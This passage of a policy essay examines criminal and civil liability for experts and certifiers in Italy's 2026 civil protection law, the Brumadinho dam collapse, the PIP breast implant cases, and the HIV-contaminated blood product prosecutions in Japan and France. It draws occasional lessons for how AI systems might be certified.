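The mayors wanted Parliament to exempt volunteers, coordinators, local councillors and mayors from criminal liability in all civil protection work, including work outside emergencies, unless they had acted intentionally or with gross negligence (a serious departure from required care). They reserved the right to take "more pervasive and effective" action until Parliament did so. The suspension was therefore a form of strike as well as a sign of fear. It shows that liability can make people stop work, but not how many would have stopped if they had no demand to press.

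It also succeeded. Nello Musumeci, the minister for civil protection, presented the bill on 30 January 2026. In June, after the Senate had begun examining it, he and Luca Ciriani, the minister for relations with Parliament, published a much more protective amendment prepared with the justice ministry. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ddl protezione civile* quotes Musumeci as wanting to "restore serenity" to civil protection without excusing anyone from working scrupulously. Maiani had also used the word "serenity" to describe what the commission lost in 2012.

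The Senate passed the bill on 4 August 2026 by a show of hands, with the opposition abstaining (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor). Parliament gave its final approval on 21 October. *Mattarella promulga la legge sulla Protezione Civile e scrive a Meloni* (Italpress, 2026) reported on 12 November that President Sergio Mattarella had signed the law. Mattarella accompanied the law with a critical letter to the prime minister and the presidents of both chambers.

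### How article 42-ter works

The law adds two articles to the Civil Protection Code. Article 42-bis requires the prime minister, or the minister in charge of civil protection, to issue guidelines within twelve months that set minimum training standards and recommend how to carry out civil protection work. Article 42-ter makes those guidelines a defence to criminal charges. The wording discussed here comes from the Senate's text of 4 August (Camera dei deputati, *Disposizioni in materia di protezione civile*, 2026). Press accounts describe the final law in the same terms.

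The first paragraph of article 42-ter is a safe harbour, a rule that protects from liability anyone who followed a stated procedure or standard. A protected person who causes harm through negligence is not punishable if they followed the guidelines or, where there are none, good practice. The guidelines or practices must have suited the particular case. A court decides whether they did, so proof that the defendant followed them is not enough on its own.

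A separate paragraph raises the level of fault required for liability for people who cannot use the safe harbour. Volunteers are liable only for gross negligence, whatever civil protection work they were doing. Public authorities and professional staff get the same protection only for urgent measures taken while managing an emergency. They remain liable for ordinary negligence in forecasting and prevention.

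The last paragraph lists factors for judges to consider when they assess whether someone was at fault and how seriously. These include scientific uncertainty, how predictable the event was, the urgency of the situation, the reliability of the available data, limits on staff and money, and, where several people worked together, each person's specific role. A good defence lawyer would already have raised most of these points, but they are harder for a judge to ignore when they are in the statute.

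The original bill covered only negligent manslaughter and negligent injury, and its safe harbour excused only lack of skill. Italian law distinguishes lack of skill from carelessness and from rashness. A seismologist who misreads a record lacks skill, one who never looks at it is careless, and one who says there is no danger before the record arrives is rash. The Camera dei deputati research dossier on the bill explains that the Senate committee extended the safe harbour to all three and to every negligent offence. The committee also added the limits based on gross negligence.

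Italian doctors have a similar but narrower safe harbour under a 2017 law. According to the dossier, the Court of Cassation has held that doctors remain punishable for even slight carelessness or rashness, and for gross lack of skill in applying the right guideline. The safe harbour therefore mainly covers a doctor who chose the right guideline and made a minor technical error in following it. Article 42-ter sets no such limits, but the courts may add some, since they have also ruled that doctors cannot rely on guidelines that did not fit the patient.

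### Whom the law protects

The beneficiaries of Article 42-ter include the prime minister, regional presidents and mayors; the staff of the Department of Civil Protection and of regional and local civil protection offices; officials who coordinate rescues for the interior ministry; and registered volunteers. The article also covers anyone in the "operational structures" listed in article 13 of the Code.

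The Major Risks Commission is not on this list, but appears elsewhere in the Code as a consultative body. Some of its members qualify through their employers, because article 13 includes INGV, the National Research Council and other national research institutes with a civil protection role. A university professor on the commission has a less clear claim. The professor's lawyer could argue that advising the department makes someone part of the operational system, but a court might well reject this because Parliament listed the protected groups in detail.

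The paragraph on scientific uncertainty is not expressly limited to the listed groups, so a professor outside them could probably still rely on it. But the safe harbour and the gross negligence rule apply only to those groups. Some of the scientists convicted in the L'Aquila case would therefore have had a weaker claim to protection than the city's mayor.

The same law also guarantees the staff of regional and local civil protection offices legal protection in civil and criminal cases arising from their work. An outside adviser would have to get an equivalent promise from a university or from the department.

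### The criticism

Mattarella signed the law rather than sending it back to Parliament for another vote, but in a letter he questioned whether Parliament should keep writing special criminal rules for one occupation after another. He warned that other professions may ask for the same treatment and called for a coherent framework based on common principles, according to Sky TG24's *Legge su protezione civile, Mattarella firma ma muove rilievi* (2026).

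He also objected to the breadth of the exemption. Giornale di Brescia's *Scudo penale alla Protezione civile* explains that it covers carelessness and rashness as well as lack of skill, whereas the exemption for doctors covers only lack of skill. By the newspaper's reading, it almost always removes liability for slight negligence and often removes it for gross negligence. Someone who follows suitable guidelines is rarely grossly negligent, but a civil protection officer could, for example, follow the recommended procedure for issuing a flood warning and send it to the wrong valley. The exemption applies however serious the fault, so the officer could claim it, whereas a doctor who made a comparable mistake could not.

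The local officials the newspaper interviewed were less troubled. Laura Trecani, the mayor of Ospitaletto, called the law fair because volunteers and mayors often act without full information, but she agreed that it needs clear criteria and training. Giovanmaria Tognazzi, who runs civil protection for the province of Brescia, said that he and his colleagues did not want to be a privileged group.

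A more serious problem is that the prime minister or the civil protection minister will issue the guidelines, and the prime minister is among the people they protect. According to the dossier, the law also contains no procedure for updating them. A government could therefore benefit its own officials by issuing undemanding guidelines or leaving them unchanged as the science advances. Because the guidelines must suit the particular case, judges can reject inadequate ones, but only after a disaster and a prosecution. Any safe harbour for people who certify AI would carry the same risk if the certifiers, or the government that wanted the certificate, wrote the standard.

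The law also does not grant immunity from prosecution, so defendants may still have to go through an investigation, and perhaps a trial, to show that they followed suitable guidelines. According to slides from a 2025 conference on landslide risk, published by Italy's environmental research institute (ISPRA, 2025), many criminal proceedings against civil protection workers end without a conviction but still affect staff severely, because being prosecuted is a punishment in itself. The government proposed the number of criminal trials as one measure of its bill's success. This is a sensible way to measure the burden on staff, but it would not show whether warnings had become more accurate.

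### How the law would have applied on 31 March 2009

If article 42-ter had been in force when the scientists met in L'Aquila, both the meeting and De Bernardinis's television interview would have counted as civil protection work, which under the Code includes forecasting risks and informing the public. But the seven defendants would not all have had the same protection.

| Defendant | Position in 2009 | Protected by article 42-ter? |
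|---|---|---|
| De Bernardinis | Deputy head of the Department of Civil Protection | Yes, as department staff |
| Dolce | Head of the department's seismic risk office | Yes, as department staff |
| Boschi, Selvaggi | INGV | Probably, through INGV |
| Calvi | University of Pavia, and head of an earthquake engineering centre that worked with the department | Unclear |
| Barberi, Eva | University professors | Doubtful |

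The defendants with protection would first have tried the safe harbour. Italy had no official guidelines of this kind in 2009, so they would have had to show they followed good practice. The prosecutors could have pointed to the international guidelines that Imperiale and Vanclay cite, which recommended looking at housing and emergency plans. The scientists could have answered that good practice for a seismologist meant describing the seismology correctly. Judge Billi and the appeal judges disagreed on almost exactly this point under the old law, and article 42-ter would not have settled it without written guidelines.

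The rule on gross negligence would probably not have applied. It protects officials and staff only when they take urgent measures to manage an emergency, and on 31 March the swarm had caused little damage. The meeting's purpose was to assess what might happen next. Defence lawyers could have called a city full of frightened people an emergency, but the scientists took no urgent measures that evening, and reassuring people hardly counts as one. Prosecutors would therefore have had to prove only ordinary negligence by the seven, as in the real trial.

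The six scientists would have gained most from the list of factors for judging fault. Article 42-ter would have required Billi, who treated the seven defendants as a single group, to consider each person's specific role, the limits of the data and the difficulty of predicting earthquakes. The appeal judges considered much of this anyway when they acquitted the six in 2014. If the factors had been law in 2012, the scientists would have had a better chance of acquittal then and might have avoided two years as convicted men.

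De Bernardinis would have gained much less. Scientific uncertainty helps a defendant who acknowledged it, and he had ignored it on television. Announcing the scientists' conclusions before they met was also rash in the Italian legal sense. The original bill would not have protected him against a charge of rashness. The final law could have, but only if he had followed good practice, and such an announcement is very unlikely to qualify.

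The families could still have sued whichever way the criminal case ended. Article 42-ter deals with criminal punishment and does not abolish claims for damages. Billi had set the damages at more than €9 million, according to RNZ.

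## Paid certifiers: the Brumadinho dam and the PIP breast implants

Engineers in Brazil declared the Brumadinho mining dam stable in September 2018, although their signatures exposed them to lawsuits and prosecution. Luciano Maiani and the Friuli mayors had expected such liability to make careful people stop work. Four months after the engineers signed, the dam collapsed and killed 270 people. The mine's owner had hired the engineers, who worked for the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification group. Another German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had for years approved the quality controls of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

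Both firms issued formal certificates. Neither can therefore use the defence that saved the six L'Aquila scientists, who had only advised a public authority.

### What a stability declaration is

Iron ore mines produce a wet waste called tailings, which companies often store behind dams. Vale, a Brazilian mining company, owned Dam I at the Córrego do Feijão mine near the town of Brumadinho. MPMG, the state prosecution service of Minas Gerais, describes the dam in its criminal complaint against Vale and TÜV SÜD. The mine's owners had raised the dam in stages since 1976, building each new wall above the last and further back, towards the stored tailings. This method is cheap, but it makes the dam's strength depend partly on the waste. Until 2005 the owners deposited tailings without technical control, which left loose layers between firmer ones. By 2019 the dam stood 86 metres high and held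 about 12 million cubic metres of tailings. More than 600 people used the mine's canteen, offices and workshops directly below it.

Brazilian rules required Vale to file a stability declaration for the dam every March and September. The mine's owner and the engineer responsible for the assessment both sign it. An outside auditor can guarantee the dam's stability, decline to guarantee it, or report that the data are too poor to reach a conclusion. Engineers say that a dam "passes" or "does not pass". To avoid conflicts of interest, state rules bar the mine's employees from carrying out the audit, but the owner still hires the auditor.

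A positive declaration also made a state inspection less likely. According to MPMG, state inspectors in 2017 gave priority to dams whose owners had not filed a declaration on time and to those whose auditors had not guaranteed stability. In 2018 they added dams that could do great damage. *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years* (Gilberto Costa, 2026) quotes the journalist Cristina Serra as saying that public agencies don't visit the sites and accept whatever documents the companies submit. If Serra is right, the auditor's signature was often the only independent check on a dam.

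Auditors base the declaration mainly on the factor of safety, which is the strength of the dam divided by the load that pushes it towards failure. At a factor of 1, the dam is on the point of failing. Engineers demand a margin above 1 because they can't measure the strength of buried material exactly. If they calculate a factor of 1.2 but the tailings are 20% weaker than they assumed, the true factor is 0.96 and the dam fails.

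The calculated number also depends on the method and on the assumptions about the material. An engineer who changes either can turn a failing result into a pass without any work on the dam. Sometimes the change is legitimate, because new samples show that the material is stronger than first assumed.

### How the dam passed in 2018

Outside auditors issued six positive declarations for Dam I between September 2017 and September 2018. The engineering firm Tractebel issued the first three, the last in March 2018. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary issued one in June and two in September.

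Prosecutors at MPMG allege that since at least 2017 the dam's factor of safety had been below the acceptable minimum and its estimated probability of failure above the acceptable maximum. They say that staff at both Vale and TÜV SÜD knew this, and that the dam should have failed every safety assessment in that period. The two dangers the prosecutors name are internal erosion, in which seeping water carries material out of the dam, and liquefaction, in which wet, loose material suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid.

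*TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, a case profile by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that tracks lawsuits against companies, gives the clearest account of the change of method. In March 2018 the subsidiary reported problems with the dam's drainage, and its recommendations went largely unheeded. Its employees then found that the dam did not reach the necessary factor of safety. They adopted a new method of calculation, which the profile describes as faulty, and declared the dam safe.

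TÜV SÜD denies the allegations. If this sequence is right, it counts heavily against the declaration. An engineer can have good reasons to prefer a new method, but engineers who look for one only after a failing result will tend to stop looking once the dam passes. A fair test is whether they would have adopted the method if it had given a lower number.

Jan Erik Spangenberg, a lawyer for the relatives in a civil case in Munich, says that the Brazilian employees had doubts and showed a presentation to a German engineer, and that the decision to certify the dam followed immediately. Knauth (2026), in *Unfall*, reports this account and a Brazilian engineer's testimony on 2 December that colleagues had seen the German engineer as a kind of superior. The testimony helps the claimants connect the German company to the certificate, but it does not show what the German engineer told the Brazilians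 to do.

Prosecutors at MPMG also accuse Vale of retaliating against and rewarding outside consultancies, and describe its relationship with TÜV SÜD as one of pressure, collusion, rewards and conflict of interest. Pressure and collusion are different accusations, and an engineer who gives in to a threat deserves more sympathy than one who signs in return for more work. Neither has a good excuse, though, because an auditor's job is to refuse to certify a dam that fails its audit.

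The prosecutors quote internal messages, including an email of 31 July 2018 in which a Vale executive manager told a specialist at the company that the dam was "more sinister than I imagine". The email was sent between TÜV SÜD's June and September declarations. It is good evidence that people inside Vale were worried, but it proves little about what the auditors knew, because they did not receive it.

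According to Gilberto Costa, TÜV SÜD argues that its declarations were legitimate and followed the law and technical standards, and that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued them. The collapse alone does not refute this, because a dam can weaken in four months. Changing the method could also have been lawful, even if unwise, if the rules left that choice to the engineer. But the September declaration was supposed to support the dam's use until the following March, and an auditor who knew the margin was thin would have had reason to doubt that it would last that long.

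### The collapse and the criminal cases

At 12:28 on 25 January 2019, a camera recorded small cracks low on the left side of the Brumadinho dam. Seven seconds later the failure had spread across its whole width. The mud reached the buildings below almost at once. The usually cited death toll is 270, or 272 including the unborn babies of two victims.

Brazilian prosecutors charged eleven people from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, along with both companies. The homicide charge is much more serious than the one at L'Aquila, where prosecutors alleged only negligence. The Brazilian prosecutors allege that the accused knew how dangerous the dam was and accepted the risk that people would die, which Brazilian law treats as intentional homicide. A certifier who was merely careless should therefore not be convicted on that charge, so the evidence about what the engineers knew when they changed their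 method matters more than whether the method was right.

The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional matters, ruled that state prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong court, and the case had to restart in a federal one (Brito and Boadle, *Brazil superior court rejects Brumadinho indictments on procedural grounds*). Hearings opened on 23 February 2026. The court plans to hear survivors, witnesses and defendants until May 2027, after which Judge Raquel Vasconcelos Alves de Lima may send the case to a jury. In its notice, the federal court counts 272 homicides and describes the case as one of the largest in the history of Brazil's federal courts (TRF6, 2026).

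In June 2026, four of the accused engineers, three from TÜV SÜD and one from Vale, asked the Superior Court to throw out the prosecution before a verdict, according to Mariana Costa's *Brumadinho* (2026).

In March 2024 a regional court dismissed the case against Fábio Schvartsman, Vale's chief executive at the time of the collapse, because it saw no evidence that he was involved. The Superior Court reversed that decision by a majority on 7 April 2026, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026). The ruling restored the charges without deciding whether they are true. *Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO*, from a mining news site, reports that the judges held that the regional court had exceeded its powers, and that the case involves 16 accused and more than 160 witnesses.

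Schvartsman, who now runs the steel company CSN, asked the Supreme Federal Court on 2 December to halt both reinstated cases, one for homicide and one for environmental crimes (Pedroso de Campos (2026), in *Ex-Vale aciona STF para trancar ações por Brumadinho*).

In Germany, Munich prosecutors have been investigating a TÜV SÜD manager on suspicion of negligent homicide since 2019. Five bereaved Brazilians and two nonprofits filed a complaint in October of that year. Negligent homicide is easier to prove than the Brazilian charge because prosecutors would not have to show that the manager accepted the risk of deaths, but they have not yet charged the manager. In May 2026 they said they expected to finish the investigation by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

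The time limit for the charge expires in January 2029, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supported the complaint. A trial would have to deal with foreign witnesses and disputed engineering before then.

### The claim against the German parent company

About 1,500 relatives, survivors and affected municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for more than €600 million. The German court must apply Brazilian law because the harm happened in Brazil. At three days of hearings in May 2026, a court-appointed expert from the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg explained that law to the judges, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). The law firm represents the claimants, so its optimism about the hearings carries little weight. It says parents, children and partners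 of the dead are each seeking around €680,000.

The court is examining whether the parent company is responsible for the dam collapse in Brazil. It scheduled three hearings for December 2026 to question two Brazilian engineers and a German one. The technical reports the court had commissioned were still outstanding in late November, according to the Catholic news agency KNA (2026, *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*).

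The claimants argue that a refusal to certify the dam would have saved lives, because the authorities would have evacuated people and nobody would have gone to work in the mine. TÜV SÜD can't easily reply that somebody else made the decision, as an adviser might, because under the federal rules anything that might compromise a dam's safety started an emergency procedure. A declaration that the dam did not pass should therefore have started one.

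TÜV SÜD could argue that Vale would have ignored a refusal or found another auditor. The Brazilian prosecutors' accusation that Vale concealed emergencies lends some support to this argument. But if courts accepted it, any auditor could escape liability by arguing that another might have signed, and the declaration would not protect anyone.

### Whom a certifier owes a duty: the PIP implants

The Brumadinho claimants had no contract with TÜV SÜD, and the women who received PIP's breast implants had none with TÜV Rheinland. Courts in the implant cases had to decide whether a certifier paid by a manufacturer also has a legal duty to the people who use the product.

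Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, used an unapproved industrial silicone gel in many of its implants because it was cheaper than the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women in many countries had the implants. A court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland, maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

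As a "notified body", a private company that a government authorises to assess medical devices, TÜV Rheinland had to examine the implants' design documents and audit PIP's quality system. European law did not require it to certify that each implant was safe. If it approved both the design and the quality system, PIP could put the CE mark on its implants and sell them throughout the European Union. TÜV Rheinland then had to inspect PIP periodically to check that it was following the approved system. The rules allowed unannounced visits but did not expressly require them. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced beforehand.

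Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that an inspector who read the delivery notes and invoices would have seen that PIP was not using the approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive on medical devices required, and the EU court answered in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15) in February 2017.

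The EU court ruled in the certifier's favour that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. It must, however, take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The court also ruled, in patients' favour, that notified bodies exist to protect the people who receive the devices, but it left each country to decide when a failure to do so leads to damages.

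Under this arrangement, a certifier may never see the warning sign that would oblige it to look harder. It will probably miss any sign in the invoices if it never checks them, and a fraudulent manufacturer is unlikely to reveal one during a visit it has had weeks to prepare for.

German and French courts reached different conclusions about TÜV Rheinland. In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim because the certifier had received no indication that anything was wrong. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015. The Court of Cassation overturned the Aix judgment in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the court of appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

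German law later moved closer to French law. In February 2020 the Federal Court of Justice ruled in a health insurer's case that a notified body can be liable to patients under German law if it breaches its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court. Judges in both countries came to accept that patients can sue, and disagreed mainly about whether a competent auditor would have noticed the fraud. A certifier can't easily predict how a court will answer that question ten years later.

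The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices also made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. This will probably work better than relying on the fear of damages to make auditors investigate more closely, because an inspector no longer has to risk offending a client by choosing to arrive without warning.

Certifiers in other industries have not found much shelter in Europe either. The EU court has refused immunity to private companies that certify ships.

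### Why liability did not stop them

TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland both knew that they could be sued if they were badly wrong, but they also had reason to please the client, who paid the fee and decided whom to hire next time. Refusing to certify the dam would have hurt TÜV SÜD immediately, because Vale could have been angry the same day, whereas the dam might never have collapsed.

The threat of a lawsuit can be weak. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor thinks a dam has a 1-in-500 chance of collapsing while its certificate is valid, and that a court would hold the auditor liable after half of such collapses. A claim of €600 million then has an expected cost of €600,000, which might be enough to make the auditor refuse to certify the dam. But if the claimants can sue only a subsidiary with €10 million in assets, the subsidiary can't lose more than that, so the expected cost falls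 to €10,000, and the next few contracts with a large mining company are easily worth more.

The Munich court's decision on the parent company therefore matters for deterrence as well as for the families. A corporate group that can leave its liabilities with a small subsidiary abroad has less reason to check what that subsidiary signs. Individual engineers risk prison themselves, but they may also fear for their jobs if they lose an important client, and they can reassure themselves that the dam has stood for forty years.

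Earlier cases had given them little reason to expect punishment soon. In November 2015 another dam in Minas Gerais, owned by Samarco, a joint venture of Vale and the mining company BHP, collapsed near Mariana and killed 19 people. When TÜV SÜD's engineers signed in 2018, no court had convicted anyone over it. *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse* (Fonseca, 2026) reported in September 2026 that an appeal court had convicted Samarco and three former managers, almost eleven years after the disaster, while Vale and BHP remained acquitted.

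Vale had far more to lose than any auditor. The Brumadinho collapse wiped about $19 billion off its market value in a day, yet the company had kept a canteen below the dam. If the risk of such a loss did not make Vale act, a distant and uncertain claim for damages was unlikely to have much effect on a contractor it paid.

Competition weakens the threat further. Vale had used Tractebel for the March 2018 declaration and TÜV SÜD for the one in June, so its auditors could see that it was able to change firms. An auditor who expects a rival to sign anyway may conclude that refusing would lose the contract without saving anyone. Vale needed only one signature, so if several auditors reasoned this way, a dam that most of them distrusted could still be certified.

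In ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), the organisation's Cannelle Lavite says that the slow German proceedings expose a wider pattern of "organized irresponsibility in the certification industry", and that a lack of accountability lets systemic failures persist. Faster trials would make liability more frightening, but they would not change who pays the auditor. Two disasters also cannot show that liability never works. If an auditor refuses to certify a weak dam and the client then empties or repairs it, there is no collapse for journalists to report, so such refusals may be common but go unnoticed. A fair estimate of liability's effect would require counting how often auditors refused in places with and without strict liability.

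These cases most directly suggest remedies that limit the client's power over the certifier. A regulator could choose the auditor, pay it from a fund to which all mine owners contribute, and require the owner to disclose every earlier refusal by an auditor to certify the dam. An auditor could then fail a dam without losing the next contract, and a second firm would know that the first had declined to sign. If AI developers could choose and pay the panel that certified their systems, they would have the same power over it that Vale had over its auditors.

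## Doctors and officials prosecuted over HIV-contaminated blood products

Brazil's dam auditors had to decide every six months whether to sign again, but an approved medicine stays on sale until somebody removes it. In the 1980s, doctors and officials in Japan and France left blood products in use while evidence grew that they carried HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. Prosecutors later charged them for failing to stop the products' use, and judges had to decide when each defendant had known enough to act.

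### Clotting products and heat treatment

People with haemophilia, an inherited disease, lack one of the proteins that make blood clot, usually factor VIII or factor IX. Doctors replace the missing protein with one taken from donated blood. They once used a frozen extract called cryoprecipitate, which came from only a few donors. Manufacturers then developed concentrates that patients could keep in a refrigerator and inject at home. According to *Trois ministres en procès* (1999), a Le Monde supplement on the French affair, each batch contained blood plasma from several thousand donors, so one infected donor could contaminate the doses of hundreds of patients.

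A study of 245 French and Belgian haemophiliacs showed how much pooling plasma raised the risk of HIV infection. Among French patients who had frequent injections, 60% were infected, compared with 3% of the Belgians who had stayed on cryoprecipitate.

Heating a blood-product concentrate inactivates HIV. Nundy (1992), in *Aids victims were doomed by economics*, reports that in May 1983 the American company Travenol told Michel Garretta, of France's national blood transfusion centre, that it was heating all its blood products. Heating was known to kill hepatitis, but nobody had yet proved that it worked against AIDS. In October 1984, the US National Hemophilia Foundation recommended heated products while warning that the protection was still unproven. The World Health Organization recommended products treated to kill viruses in April 1985.

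Doctors also disagreed about what an infection meant for the patient. The first tests detected antibodies, which often mean a person is protected against a disease, and French doctors called people who tested positive "healthy carriers". In a September 1985 poll, 87% of French doctors thought the fear of AIDS was exaggerated. The defendants' claims of uncertainty had some basis, though the uncertainty shrank almost every month in 1985.

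### Two Japanese defendants and one patient

The concentrates infected at least 1,430 Japanese haemophiliacs, about a third of the country's total, according to The Japan Times' *Ex-health official guilty in patient's AIDS death* (2001).

Takeshi Abe, Japan's leading expert on haemophilia, headed the government's AIDS panel in 1983 and 1984. He opposed swift approval of the heat-treated blood products that other countries were already using (the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor Not Guilty in Death of Hemophiliac*). After his arrest in 1996, he insisted that he had done his best for patients and that the risks of AIDS had been unclear (The Spokesman-Review's *Doctor Accused Of Allowing Tainted Blood*).

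The charge against Abe concerned his work as a physician, not his advice to the government. In May and June 1985, a subordinate at Teikyo University Hospital, acting on Abe's orders, gave a haemophiliac unheated blood products three times. The patient died of AIDS in 1991. The Tokyo District Court acquitted Abe on 28 March 2001, finding that too little was known about HIV at the time for him to have clearly anticipated the consequences (The Japan Times, *Abe acquitted of negligence in HIV blood products scandal*, 2001). The judges also compared him with other specialists and noted that most Japanese hospitals were using the same products (The Japan Times, *Not guilty is not innocent*, 2001).

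This comparison was generous to Abe, who had more reason than most specialists to be suspicious. He had advised the government on AIDS, and in March 1985 newspapers had reported that two haemophiliacs at his own hospital carried the virus. If his opposition delayed the heated products, it helped make the unheated ones normal practice, and that practice then counted in his favour. Judge Billi went to the other extreme at L'Aquila and judged the defendants against their own expertise.

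No higher court reviewed the reasoning. Prosecutors appealed, but the Tokyo High Court halted the case in February 2004 because Abe, then 87, had become mentally incompetent (The Japan Times' *HIV trial ends as Abe, 87, is deemed feeble* (2004)).

Akihito Matsumura ran the health ministry division responsible for the safety of blood products from July 1984 to June 1986. Prosecutors charged him over two deaths, including that of Abe's patient. In September 2001, the Tokyo District Court acquitted him over that patient's death, for much the same reason it had acquitted Abe, but convicted him over the death of a man infected in April 1986. It sentenced him to one year in prison, suspended for two years. No Japanese court had previously convicted an individual bureaucrat over an official decision.

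The court acquitted both Abe and Matsumura over the infection of mid-1985. It convicted Matsumura over a later infection because he was still in charge of the products in 1986, when the danger was much better understood. The prosecutors did not accuse Abe of causing an infection that late, so the two verdicts do not show that Japanese law is harder on officials than on scientists.

### When failing to act became a crime

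Judge Toshio Nagai held that Matsumura could have foreseen the deaths by the end of 1985. The Supreme Court of Japan's *2005 (A) 947* (2008), which upheld his conviction, sets out the evidence. By July 1985, the ministry's AIDS council had recognised five haemophiliacs as AIDS patients, four of whom had already died. In December, members of two advisory committees asked for the minutes to record their opinion that the ministry should end the use of unheated products once heated ones were approved. Matsumura saw those minutes, and they later helped to prove what he knew. Unlike the L'Aquila scientists' caveat, this warning was on record while an official could still act on it.

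Heat-treated factor IX was on sale in Japan by January 1986, but between 13 January and 10 February the manufacturer Green Cross sold 160 bottles of its unheated version to a trading company. Seven reached a hospital in Osaka in late March. A doctor there gave three to a man having an operation related to liver disease. The man did not have haemophilia, and there were other ways to stop the bleeding. He died of AIDS in December 1995.

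Matsumura's lawyers argued that drug companies and doctors were mainly responsible for preventing such harm, that officials have no legal duty to issue informal guidance, and that his division did not hold the power to order a recall. The Supreme Court accepted much of this and agreed that an official's inaction may justify discipline, or compensation from the state, without being a crime.

The court nevertheless found a duty under criminal law, for three reasons. Continued use of the products would almost inevitably infect patients, most of whom would die. Doctors and patients could not tell which bottles were contaminated, so they could not prevent infection. And the state had approved the products, so companies and hospitals were likely to go on using them casually unless it announced a clear policy.

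The minister held the formal powers, but the court said Matsumura should have consulted other divisions and urged the companies to act. Nothing serious prevented him from doing so. He could have asked the two suppliers to swap their unsold unheated stock for heated products, and asked doctors to avoid non-essential use. This rule demands a lot of officials because it makes them answerable for how they use their influence as well as their legal authority. It is also narrow, since few regulators ever face a product almost certain to kill many of its users.

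After the trial, Matsumura's lawyers questioned whether one person should bear sole responsibility for government policy. The Supreme Court ruled that he was not solely responsible but could not escape his share. In 2000 a court in Osaka had sentenced three former presidents of Green Cross to prison over the same patient. One died while their appeals were pending. The appeal judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, reduced the other two sentences to 18 and 14 months but did not suspend them. The executives whose company sold the products were therefore punished more harshly than Matsumura, who had failed to stop the sales as a government official.

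The duty to withdraw a product assumes that someone is still able to withdraw it. A trading company held Green Cross's bottles of blood products for weeks, and a recall during that time would have reached them. A panel that certified a superintelligence as safe and later discovered a danger might find that nobody could withdraw it.

### Stocks, money and delay in France

France's national transfusion centre made clotting products and, from 1982, was the only body allowed to import them, so it controlled its competitors' access to the market. It was also building a factory at Les Ulis that had no equipment for heating the products and was obsolete before it opened. Garretta became the centre's director-general in October 1984.

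The warnings came from within the health ministry and the transfusion centre. On 22 November 1984, Jean-Baptiste Brunet, an epidemiologist at the ministry, told the government's advisory commission on transfusion how serious the epidemic was. In January 1985, Jean-Pierre Allain, the centre's head of research, wrote to Garretta that 47% of French haemophiliacs were already infected. In March, Brunet warned in a note that all products made from pooled Parisian blood were probably contaminated. The director general of health, Jacques Roux, wrote "seen" on the note and passed it to a ministerial adviser.

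On 7 May, Garretta told the health authorities that a delay of three months would mean the deaths of five to ten haemophiliacs and some of their relatives. He proposed to supply heated products by July. According to Le Monde, an internal note of the same day was based on the assumption that the centre would first distribute all its stock of "contaminating" products. At the end of May, Garretta told colleagues that all the centre's batches were probably contaminated, and that it was up to the authorities to forbid their sale, "with the financial consequences that this represents". Two weeks later, he advised local transfusion centres to insure themselves against future liability.

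The authorities did not ban unheated products. Their advisory commission accepted a transition period, and a decree of 23 July only ended reimbursement for them from 1 October. Garretta and the government each left the decision to the other, and patients went on injecting the unheated stock.

At his trial, Garretta admitted errors but said he had believed that American companies were promoting heated products only to enter the French market. The companies probably did want French customers, but that was not evidence against heating. His belief also does not explain why he kept distributing the old stock after calling the switch urgent.

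### Why the French courts chose deception

On 23 October 1992, a Paris court convicted Garretta and Allain of deceiving buyers about the quality of a product, under a 1905 law on commercial fraud. Garretta received four years in prison and a fine of 500,000 francs, the maximum. Allain received four years, two of them suspended, although the prosecution had asked for a fully suspended sentence (Nundy, 1992, *Doctors jailed in HIV-blood trial*). Roux received a suspended four-year sentence for failing to assist people in danger. The court acquitted Robert Netter, who ran the national health laboratory.

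Families of the victims wanted the far more serious charge of poisoning. The judges of the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris wrote in *La contamination d'hémophiles par le virus du SIDA lors de transfusions sanguines* (1992) that poisoning someone means seeking that person's death. They found proof that Garretta and Allain had intended to deceive, but none that they had intended to kill. They warned that if knowing about a danger were enough, the crime could extend to manufacturers of food, medicines and cosmetics.

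In July 1993, the appeal judges upheld the deception convictions and Garretta's acquittal on a separate charge of involuntary homicide. They also cut Roux's suspended sentence to three years and gave Netter a suspended sentence of one year (Cour d'appel de Paris' *La contamination d'hémophiles par le virus du SIDA ne constitue pas un* (1993)).

About 1,200 French haemophiliacs were infected and 250 had died by 1992, but in most cases nobody could establish whether the infection dated from the months covered by the trial. A deception charge avoided this problem because prosecutors had to show only that the centre misled people about what they were buying, not which bottle had caused a death.

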